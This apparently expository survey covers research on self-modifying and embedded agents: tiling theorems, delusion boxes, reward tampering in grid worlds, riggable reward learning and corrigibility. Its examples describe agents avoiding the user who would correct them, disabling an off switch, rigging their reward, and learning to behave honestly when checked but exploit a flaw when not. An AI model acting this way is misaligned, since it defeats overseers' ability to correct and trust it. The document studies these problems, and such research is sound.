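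Even an agent with a stable goal may want to rewrite itself, depending on its decision theory. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10, or $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that decides afresh at that point will refuse. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay, even though its goal is still to have more money. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

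In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its entire policy at once. For any policy that involves self-rewriting, Demski and colleagues construct a second policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. If the first policy has a robot alter its circuits with a soldering iron, the second has the robot only pretend to, then act as the altered robot would have. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects how well an agent does. The second policy therefore does exactly as well as the first, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

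Fairness plays much the same role here as modification independence does for Everitt and colleagues. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* follows Yudkowsky in holding that every tiling result has to assume fairness, because the environment could otherwise punish agents for how they think. This theorem would also fail against the opponent who reads source code.

An agent that decides everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self, so Demski and colleagues also prove a theorem for an agent that chooses one action at a time. This agent knows that it will follow the same rule later, but not what it will do. The theorem needs strong assumptions. A rewrite may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not trigger further rewrites. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and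 colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean Principle.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up, relaxes that last assumption. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, a rewrite can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. For an agent that learns in the right way, the average error over time shrinks to zero. The result still needs either an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations relate to one another or a requirement that the agent explore. The average can also shrink to zero while a few large errors remain, and one of those could lead to a rewrite that the agent can't undo.

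The wider problem is unsolved. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describes Demski's attempt to improve the theorems by letting different instances of an agent communicate. *Coherent Care*, written while Demski was preparing a further theorem, identifies a need for more work on cases where the concepts an agent uses to describe the world change. Demski thinks this matters for trust between people and AI systems, which may use different concepts. *Abram Demski*, a description of Demski's research for the MATS training programme, still refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

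Ben Goertzel instead asks only that goals change slowly or settle down. His *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes giving a system a further goal about how its goals may change. One version uses the contraction mapping theorem. If a process always brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion, repeating it leads to a single resting point. Suppose the first revision moves a system's goals by one unit, and each later revision moves them at most half as far as the one before. The total movement can't exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 units, however many revisions follow.

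Goertzel only sketches the proofs, and the argument applies to a real system only if it satisfies the condition, at least on average. But the approach suits an agent that expects some drift and wants to limit it. Goertzel also doubts that designers can protect goals by making part of the code unchangeable. The changeable parts may end up bypassing the fixed ones, and a system that deals with people can ask or bribe someone to change the code it can't change itself.

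### Could a proof cover a tool or a building?

A cooling fan is easier to trust than a successor in one respect. The fan doesn't prove anything, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its logic, and the Löbian obstacle does not arise. The chess agent needs to prove only that the new fan will keep the processor cool enough to run the agent's code correctly. The obstacle returns if the agent installs something that reasons for itself, as a program that prepares openings might.

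But a proof about a fan depends on facts about bearings, dust and the people who have keys to the room, which no formal system can establish on its own. The agent can prove that the code will run as before if the fan keeps turning and nobody moves it. That is useful, but most of the risk is that the fan will stop or someone will move it.

The tiling theorems don't apply well to buildings. Demski and colleagues give each self-modifying act a list of the responses it changes, and assume that the change is certain to work. They say a more realistic theory would derive the list from an understanding of what the act does. The agent might manage that for an edit to code. But to derive the list for deleting the draws from the archive that feeds the nightly training program, it would have to know which of its replies would change, and in which positions. There would probably be far too many changes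 for a theorem that allows only one at a time.

Their proof method has another problem. The robot with the soldering iron can fake the alteration because what it does to its circuits is separate from what an onlooker sees. The chess agent can't fake the deletion of its archive this way, because the missing games are both the outward result and what changes the agent. To find a twin action that leaves the room in the same state and the agent unaltered, it would first have to close the update channel by disconnecting the training program.

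Demski and colleagues suspect that some limits will remain even in the most realistic theorems about agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. A building may last for decades, so the same difficulty seems to apply to its gradual effects on the agent inside.

Where proof is impractical, Hibbard proposes estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible. This suits a machine room much better than requiring proof. Suppose that a refit would raise the chess agent's win rate from 60 to 61 percent, and so its value from 6 to 6.1, but that with probability *p* it would replace the agent's goal and leave a value of 1. The refit is then worth 6.1(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 6.1 − 5.1*p*, which is more than 6 if *p* is below about 2 percent. An agent that insisted on proof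 would turn down the refit even if *p* were one in a million.

The same calculation works for an edit to the agent's code, with a different *p*. The agent may be able to find that *p* by reading the edit, but to find *p* for the refit, it needs a model of the room that includes the agent itself.

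## From 2011: agents that are part of the world they change

The theorems about self-modification leave out changes that the world makes to the agent, whether the agent or someone else set them off. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), model such changes by placing the agent's code in the environment, which can read and rewrite it. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a description of the agent it proposes to become. The environment returns an observation and the agent's actual code for the next step, which may differ from the proposal. An outside computer of unlimited speed then runs the returned code.

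The simplest agent they describe is the "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. It benefits from learning about its environment, because it can then avoid whatever might alter its code. But suppose pressing a certain button erases the agent's code for one step, and the environment then restores it. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that the button always does this, it will never press the button again. If the button later becomes harmless, or even useful, the agent won't find out.

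Ring and Orseau also let their agents alter their own inputs, using a "delusion box." An agent that wants reward will set the box to report the maximum reward, much as the chess agent might rig the chessboard program. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r*), or about 71 percent when *r* is 0.6. From then on it has no reason to play chess or do any other task its designers had in mind, but it still has reason to protect its code, since a rewritten agent might switch the box off. In a simplified case with only one alternative program, Ring and Orseau argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent.

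### From two exchanges to one

A year later, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), simplified the model. At time *t* the agent runs the policy πₜ. It outputs an ordinary act *a*′ and a candidate next policy π′. The environment responds with an ordinary observation *o*′ and the actual next policy, πₜ₊₁. If *a* stands for the pair (*a*′, π′) and *o* for the pair (*o*′, πₜ₊₁), the value of running πₜ after a history *h* is

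*V*(πₜ, *h*) = Σ πₜ(*a*) Σ ρ(*o* | *h*, *a*) [γₜ*u*(*h*′) + *V*(πₜ₊₁, *h*′)]

The first sum runs over everything the agent might output, and πₜ(*a*) is the probability that it outputs *a*. The second runs over everything the environment might return, and ρ gives the probability of each response. The history *h*′ is *h* with *a* and *o* added, *u* is the utility function, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. (Orseau and Ring's weights add up to 1, while those in the chess examples add up to 10. This changes the scale but not which option is better.)

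This agent values the future in the same way as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. The realistic agent chooses its later policy, but this one only proposes a policy, and the environment returns the actual one.

The formula never uses *a*′ and π′ separately. The environment receives the agent's whole output and responds to it, so one can treat the output as a single string. The agent doesn't need a separate observation either, because the environment can write information straight into the agent's memory. When an opponent moves a pawn, for example, the environment can return an agent whose memory contains the new position. Orseau and Ring therefore drop the separate acts and observations and write

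*V*(πₜ, *h*) = Σ πₜ(π′) Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | *h*, π′) [γₜ*u*(*h*′) + *V*(πₜ₊₁, *h*′)]

The agent outputs a string, and the environment returns the next agent. An order for new fans and a patch to the agent's code are both output strings.

This formula corrects the chess agent's mistake of valuing the deletion of its drawn games at 6, as if the agent would go on playing the same way. Here ρ gives the probability that each possible player will be running after the nightly training. If the deletion is certain to produce the reckless player that wins four games in ten, the value of the deletion is 4. The formula also covers cases where a technician updates the agent's code or an opponent reads it.

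But when the environment can read an agent's code, no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment. For any reward-seeking agent, Orseau and Ring can describe an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

### When the environment runs the agent

So far, an outside computer with unlimited power still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring next let the environment run it. The agent's output is then one more thing that the environment produces, so its probability becomes part of ρ. After they merge the two sums, the value function is

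*V*(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ*u*(π₁ … πₜ) + *V*(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the state of the agent at time *t*, including its memory, and the sum runs over every state it might be in next. The modeller no longer has to specify how long the agent may think, because that depends on the environment. Orseau and Ring add only a limit on the length of the first program, π₁, because the best program might otherwise be infinitely long. The best agent is the π₁ of permitted length with the highest value. They see it as an advantage that such an agent can improve its hardware as well as its policy, so the theory also covers the chess agent's fans.

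Their example is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on their neighbours. The agent starts as a square block of cells. Some of these form a pattern that Orseau and Ring call its heart, and the utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart. The best initial block is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and it may have to learn about gliders to avoid them.

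Such a block might protect its heart by moving away, rearranging its own cells, or building a barrier at a distance. The same rule updates the cells in the heart, the barrier and the empty space between them, so the physics doesn't mark where the agent ends. Orseau and Ring say that the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear" once the agent and its environment start to interact. They suggest treating πₜ as a window onto the part of the world that the utility function scores. If the utility function counts live cells across the whole grid, the window covers all of it.

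### Two names for one refit

Suppose the chess agent can have its machine room refitted. The refit raises its win rate from 0.6 to 0.7 unless the work corrupts its policy, perhaps by damaging a disk, which happens with probability *q* and lowers the win rate to 0.1. At the same discount of 0.9, the refit is worth 7(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 7 − 6*q*, and leaving the room alone is worth 6. The refit is the better choice only if *q* is below one sixth.

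Now suppose that an edit to the agent's own code offers the same improvement with the same risk. The agent outputs a different string, but the environment again returns the better player with probability 1 − *q* and the corrupted one with probability *q*, so the edit is also worth 7 − 6*q*. The formula doesn't depend on whether the string was a purchase order or a patch, so the threshold is one sixth in both cases.

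The utility function could still make the agent treat edits to code and refits differently, even when their effects on later play were the same. The function scores whole histories, including the agent's proposals, so a designer could write one that deducts points for every edit to code.

The two changes will rarely carry the same risk. If *q* is one in a thousand for an edit the agent has checked line by line, and one in five for a refit by unfamiliar contractors, the edit is worth 6.994 and the refit 5.8, so the agent should make the edit and leave the room alone. If the figures were reversed, it should choose the refit instead.

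The formula can also help the agent decide when to inspect a change before going ahead. Suppose that an inspection lasts one game, which the agent plays at its old strength, and always reveals whether the change would corrupt it. The agent then goes ahead only if the change is safe, so inspecting is worth 0.6 + 0.9[7(1 − *q*) + 6*q*], or 6.9 − 0.9*q*. This is more than 7 − 6*q* when *q* is above about 2 percent. The agent should inspect changes with a risk above that level, whether they are in the room or in its code, and can skip the inspection for the rest.

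### Other ways to draw the line

Demski and Garrabrant treat the line between agent and environment in much the same way, though without a value function. Embedded agents like Emmy are smaller than their environment and have no well-defined channels for input and output. They can become more capable by making a tool, building a successor or learning. Demski and Garrabrant group all three under "robust delegation", the problem of ensuring that something more capable than the present agent will still serve that agent's goals. On this view, the same problem applies to a program that prepares openings and to the player the chess agent will be after another year of practice.

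*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats an agent's sensors, policy and actuators (the parts that carry out its actions) as part of the environment's state, and calls the agent "sensitive" to anything that changes how they work. An update channel is a sensitivity that affects the policy or the utility function. Sensitivity can also be partial. For instance, a simulated agent might need to collect some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, while nothing in the simulation can change its learning algorithm.

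Even if the world contains no sharp line between an agent and its environment, we have to draw one somewhere to talk about the agent's choices. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a way to move that line. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts available to the agent, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each pair of act and state. We can write it as a table with a row for each act and a column for each state.

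Suppose the chess agent decides whether to attack or defend and whether to keep or prune its archive, and its opponent may be strong or weak. If both decisions belong to the agent, the table has four rows and two columns. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called externalizing, which moves a choice from the agent into the environment. Externalizing the archive choice gives a table with two rows, for attacking and defending, and four columns, for the combinations of archive and opponent. Both tables contain the same eight possible worlds.

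The agent in the second table is a subagent of the agent in the first, in the way that a player is a subagent of a team. Garrabrant and colleagues also use this relation to compare one agent at different times. An agent that has committed itself to a smaller set of acts is a subagent of its earlier self. This naturally describes Ulysses after his crew have tied him to the mast.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that, within a single frame, an agent cannot observe anything it controls. This matters for agents that both read and edit their surroundings. In the paper's sense, an agent can observe whether the archive contains the drawn games on Friday only if it can carry out any plan of the form "if the archive contains them, act this way; if not, act that way". Suppose the agent also controls what the archive contains on Friday. Then one such plan would be to make sure the draws are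 missing on Friday if they are there on Friday, and present if they are not, which no agent could do.

The agent that plays on Saturday can have its own frame, in which the contents of Friday's archive are already settled and the agent's plans can depend on them. So the convention of counting an agent's memory among its observations suits the Saturday agent better than the agent deciding what to delete. Garrabrant and colleagues have not yet added probabilities to the framework, so a frame can represent the agent's options in the machine room but can't be used to judge whether the refit is worth the risk.

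In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on how an observer chooses to describe it. They use a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that applying any of these four conditions requires an arbitrary choice. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick may count as part of the person holding it, depending on the activity. In a program that learns with a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and which policy is best can depend on that choice. One could also say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

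If Abel and colleagues are right about boundaries, an agent would be unwise to base its caution on a boundary, because it could exempt any change by redrawing it. But if goals also depend on how the system is described, then so does whether a goal has survived. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames to later work, so the dispute is open. It makes little difference to the refit, because once someone has fixed a way to score chess games, a fall in the win rate from 0.6 to 0.1 is a fact about the games, however one describes the player.

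### An equation the agent can't solve

In Orseau and Ring's model, a utility function in the definition of *V* scores the agent from outside, so the function can't drift, whatever happens to the agent. The agent need not contain any representation of it. For example, the block of cells whose heart lasts longest may have nothing inside it that represents the goal of keeping a heart.

But a real chess agent has to use a stored version of its goal to work out that a corrupted policy is worth 1, and that version is on a disk in the room. If a refit alters the stored goal, the agent will judge the next refit by the altered version. The comparison between 6 and 7 − 6*q* is therefore sound only while the stored goal is intact.

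The formula also ranks initial programs, but the agent doesn't do the ranking. Orseau and Ring accept that only those who write the first program make a genuine choice, and add that these programmers are part of the environment too. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence in terms of a superintelligent designer who considers the world from outside and picks an agent to put in it. An agent in the machine room can't consider the world from outside.

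An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can get even a simple comparison wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Suppose it proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show that such a proof exists and that the agent will find it if it searches for long enough. A chess agent that could predict its own decision about the refit might reject it for an equally empty reason. An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by occasionally acting unpredictably and learning from the results, but doing that in a machine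 room is dangerous.

More computing power doesn't remove all these difficulties. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computable environment and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. It assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine the most direct way to embed AIXI, which is to have it explain its own acts by the same kinds of rules as its observations. They prove that its predictions can then fail even in a world where each reward just copies the agent's last act, 0 or 1, a pattern a person would easily spot. For some sequences of acts that follow no computable rule, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its act.

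Wyeth and Hutter partly repair this by rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to one. The agent then learns to predict any computable environment that involves no chance, but they doubt that the result extends to environments that do. Their proof of failure assumes that an adversary picks the agent's actions. The agent might never choose those actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in ordinary environments.

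AIXI has another problem if its world contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so an environment containing a second AIXI is not among those it considers. Wyeth and Hutter favour a version called reflective AIXI, which can reason about agents like itself. But it still needs unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would handle repeated self-improvement. Wyeth and Hutter also think Orseau and Ring's last model assumes so little that they are "not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence".

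Hibbard points out that the same model includes no method for calculating ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". The chess agent needs at least a rough version of ρ to estimate *q*, and an error could leave it worse off. If it puts *q* at 0.05 when the true figure is 0.3, it will expect 6.7 from the refit but get 5.2, less than the 6 it already had.

A small agent can't calculate ρ by tracing every effect of what it does. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study agents that run inside environments like the Game of Life. They prove that such an agent's capacity constrains it, however large it is. In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, so predicting one cell two steps ahead can require knowing 25 cells.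 For a heart ten cells wide and ten high, predicting 100 steps ahead can require knowing a square 210 cells wide, or 44,100 cells. That square includes the agent itself and has 441 times as many cells as the heart.

The chess agent could try to estimate *q* from its records of earlier refits, but the records are in the room too. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent could detect that its environment had altered its memory. Sometimes it could, because a record of a move that the agent's policy would never make must be false. This assumes that the policy hasn't changed since, which is what the chess agent wants to find out. But if an environment cuts off the latest part of the record, changes the last remaining observation and lets the record grow again, the agent will always see a history that looks like its own. A reliable clock would reveal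 that entries were missing, but Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could deceive a reward-seeking agent forever while keeping the number of entries correct.

An agent has less to predict if it limits what can reach it. In their paper on embedding, Orseau and Ring remark that intelligent agents last in our universe partly because of "our protective skulls". The chess agent might install a locked cabinet for the disks that hold its code and instructions. If that lowered *q* for the contractors' refit from one in five to one in twenty, the refit would be worth 6.7 instead of 5.8, and later refits would probably be safer too. The agent would first have to judge the cabinet by the same test, since installing it means letting someone handle the disks.

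## 2019 to 2021: when the goal is stored in the surroundings

A locked cabinet would keep contractors away from the disk that holds the chess agent's goal, but it would also keep out an engineer who came to correct a mistake in that goal. Between 2019 and 2021, Tom Everitt and others worked out which kinds of agent have a reason to lock the engineer out. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A program called the reward function determines how much reward each situation earns. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that some physical system has to compute the reward, and the agent may be able to alter that system as it can alter other parts of the world, though theorists usually treat the reward function as fixed.

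### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Let *A*₁ be the agent's first action, *S*₂ the state of the world one step later and *R*₂ the reward at that step. Let Θ₂ be the reward parameter, a stored setting that determines what the reward function rewards. The designers hope the agent will earn its reward along the path *A*₁ → *S*₂ → *R*₂, by moving something to where they want it. If the agent can change the stored setting, there is also a path *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *R*₂, where it affects its reward by changing what is rewarded.

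An agent can have an instrumental reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows, in a causal diagram, from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule to check several designs for unwanted motives. The check can rule out a motive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

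The longer path *A*₁ → Θ₂ → *A*₂ → *S*₃ → *R*₃ matters more for goal stability. The first action changes the setting, the setting changes the agent's next action, and that action changes the world. The arrow from Θ₂ to *A*₂ is an update channel.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

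*d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

where *d* and *r* are each either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are *d* = +1 and *r* = −1. By mistake, the agent starts with the opposite settings, which reward rocks.

Two tiles store the numbers *d* and *r*, and each number flips when the agent steps on its tile. A third tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both numbers to their intended values. The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. A wall blocks the agent's way to the right and the user's tile is directly below the agent, so the shortest route to any object crosses that tile.

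The table compares four agents. The implemented reward uses whatever settings are on the tiles at the end, and the intended reward uses the user's settings. The totals are illustrative. They apply the formula to a single step after each agent has finished, assuming that the agent can fit everything it wants into the goal area.

| Agent | What it does | Implemented reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
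| Standard | Sets *d* and *r* to +1, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Plans around changes to its reward function | Avoids the user, gathers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores such changes | Crosses the user's tile, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Learns the intended reward | Visits the user to find out, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent maximizes the reward it will actually receive, so it prefers settings that are easy to satisfy. It gets the most reward as measured by the settings on the floor, so someone who saw only its reward would think it the best of the four agents.

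At each step, the second and third agents score possible futures by the reward function they have at that moment, so neither gains anything from making the settings easier to satisfy later. Everitt and colleagues trace this remedy to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines.

The second agent also forecasts its later behaviour correctly, as an agent with the realistic value function would. At the start, *d* is −1 and *r* is +1, and the agent values each outcome by those settings. If it avoids the user, it will deliver two rocks, worth 2. If it crosses the user's tile, it will later want the diamond and deliver that instead, worth −1. If it flips only the diamond setting, it will later gather all three objects, worth 2 − 1 = 1. It therefore goes around the user.

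The third agent chooses as though it will always have its present settings. It expects to deliver two rocks whichever way it goes, so it takes the shorter route over the user's tile. The tile corrects the agent's settings, and the agent then wants the diamond. This outcome is worth −1 by its original settings, so by those settings it made a mistake, but it did as well as possible by the user's settings. The "ignorant" agents in Everitt's 2016 paper made the same forecasting error, which was a defect there, but in the grid the error lets the user correct the agent.

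This agent doesn't seek correction, though. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather the rocks and score −2. It can also contradict itself. If the correction came late, it might push rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out to make room for the diamond.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment with a similar grid, where the agent can change the rules by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The rules at first reward diamonds, as the user wants, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. An agent that used its current reward function left the word alone and collected more diamonds, though it earned less reward. The experiment shows that such an agent will not rig its goal, but because the rules were right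 from the start, it does not test whether the agent will let someone else correct a wrong goal.

### Three assumptions about the stored goal

Everitt and colleagues show that the agent that plans around changes can have only one instrumental goal concerning its reward function, which is to preserve it. This result depends on three assumptions, which the 2016 paper had combined under the name modification independence.

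The reward function must be private, meaning it affects the world only through what the agent does. If others can read it, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The chess opponent who reads source code also breaks this assumption.

It must also be uninformative, meaning that neither the settings nor the user's changes to them help the agent predict the rest of the world. Otherwise an agent might flip a tile just to see how the user reacts. If the user hurried over from the side of the room where the diamonds were, the agent would learn something useful. An agent that ignores changes has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will never look at the later settings.

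Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that it may score where the rocks and diamonds are but not which settings are in force. A function that gave an extra point whenever *d* was +1 would give the agent a reason to step on the tile even if doing so helped it achieve nothing else.

Under the private and state-based assumptions alone, the agent that ignores changes has no instrumental reason to protect or alter its reward function. These assumptions will often hold only roughly. In a shared machine room, for example, anyone who can open the agent's instruction file can treat the agent differently because of what they read there.

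### What makes a tile part of the goal

Without its labels, the grid would look like a level in a puzzle game where stepping on one square makes diamonds valuable and stepping on another makes rocks worthless, and the standard agent's trip to the diamond tile would look like clever play.

Everitt and colleagues stress that nothing in the grid marks a tile as part of the reward function. The ordinary mathematical description lists the states, the available actions, and the result and reward of each action, but this isn't enough to tell whether the agent has tampered with its goal. Someone also has to interpret part of the environment as the reward function and say under what conditions they expect that function to end up right. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent stays off the two setting tiles and doesn't walk around the user. Walking around the user changes no setting, but it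 counts as tampering because the designers were relying on the correction.

So the chess agent can try to find the parts of its goal by forecasting which objects will affect its later choices. It can't find them by looking for a special kind of object in its machine room. The second agent in the grid avoids the setting tiles because it foresees what it would do after stepping on them. If it had never learned what the tiles do, it would treat them as floor. It also has to know how to read its present goal to work out what reward a possible future would earn. In the version with pushable words, the designers can tell it how the words describe the reward.

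Part of an agent's goal may be stored in a component that nobody has labelled as part of the goal. Hibbard proposed rewarding an agent for what it believes about the world, instead of for what its camera shows, to stop it from rigging its sensors. The reward then depends on how the agent's predictive model encodes those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of 90 percent confidence in one of two possibilities, which one model might store as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining replaces the first model with the second, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, although neither the world nor the reward function has changed. An agent that plans for such changes would therefore have reason to guard its predictive model too, or to update the reward function to match.

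### The user and the accident

The agent that plans around changes applies the same test to its surroundings as to itself. It rejects both the user's tile and the diamond tile because, judged by its present goal, a correction and a corruption are both changes that would make it deliver fewer rocks. An agent that guards its surroundings as carefully as itself therefore also guards against the people who would correct it, since they are part of those surroundings.

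This is harmful only if the goal is wrong. Suppose instead that the settings are right from the start and the shortest route to the diamond crosses the tile that stores *r*. The agent that ignores changes walks across the tile, which changes *r* to +1, and then gathers the diamond and both rocks for an intended reward of −1. The agent that plans around changes goes around the tile and delivers the diamond, for an intended reward of 1. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it. Ignoring changes can also be simpler to program, because the agent doesn't have to work out what its later selves would do with other goals.

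Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same conflict in agents that learn by trial and error. They used two small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the agent's actions are often random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

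A good agent would leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky, but none of the four learning methods tested did both. Q-learning and one version of a method called Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Another version of Sarsa and an evolutionary method avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

The methods behave differently because of how they value the future. Q-learning judges a situation by the best action available there, even if something will prevent the agent from taking it, so it overlooks both the supervisor and the drunkenness. The second version of Sarsa judges a situation by the action that actually follows, so it tries to avoid both. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing how to represent each kind of interference. If the program records the action a drunken agent chose rather than the random one it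 performed, Q-learning treats the effects of the whisky as part of how the world works and learns to avoid the whisky. The designers then have to decide in advance that the whisky is a hazard and the supervisor is not.

An agent that takes its supervisor into account may also learn to deceive. In a third test, a supervisor first checked the agent in a simulation and stopped it from acting in reality if it exploited a flaw in the reward. The evolutionary method learned to do the task honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the highest reward. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both places and was caught every time. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here because it makes the flaw obvious.

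### Learning a goal without steering it

The fourth agent in the rocks-and-diamonds table avoids part of this conflict because its goal is whatever the user intends, not the settings on the floor. It can't change what the user intends, and it treats what the user tells it as evidence. If it knows that the user's tile is trustworthy, it goes there as soon as it can, even if the user is in a far corner.

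Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal the agent learns depends only on facts about the world that its actions can't change. They call a process riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn.

In one of their examples, an agent has to ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's goal gives a reward of 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's goal gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks, it gives the two goals equal weight. If it already knows both parents will say "doctor", then asking will leave it with a goal that gives at most 1, whereas it values going straight for the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1, or 4.9. It therefore never asks, and it scores −0.1 by the doctor's goal. An agent that treats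 the mother's answer as a fact about the world, whether or not it has asked her, goes straight for the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

A process can avoid this problem and still be open to manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal has a one-half chance whatever the agent does, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

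Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process. Suppose designers tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write an easy goal there itself. If they instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written if they had never switched it on, it gains nothing by rigging the envelope, and its only reason to guard the envelope is that the contents may be good evidence of that goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent could work out that a simple robot sent to the user would have received the diamond settings, and adopt them.

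These designs have drawbacks. An agent that learns what the user intends may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative if its designers made wrong assumptions about how people's instructions relate to what they want. It may also want information badly enough to interrogate the user by force. An agent that follows the hypothetical envelope will ignore a real correction that nobody would have made in the hypothetical case. Armstrong and colleagues add that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will "almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. The same conflict then arises for the learning process itself, because a process that no action can influence is also hard to repair.

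Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of the designs. The agent would learn the user's goal in an uninfluenceable way but ignore the possibility that someone will change how it learns. If the learning process went wrong, the user could replace it, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### Agents that accept correction

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" for agents that accept correction. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not prevent or cause the button press, builds only successors that behave the same way, and otherwise pursues its goal.

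In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) offers a way to convert nearly any goal into one that meets most of these conditions, with an extension for successors. As in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent's goal is part of the state of the world. Suppose reaching a target is worth 10, a tile on the way triggers a shutdown request half the time, and pressing a button to disable the tile requires a detour that subtracts 1. An agent that can't refuse requests will press the button, since a certain 9 is better than an even chance of 10.

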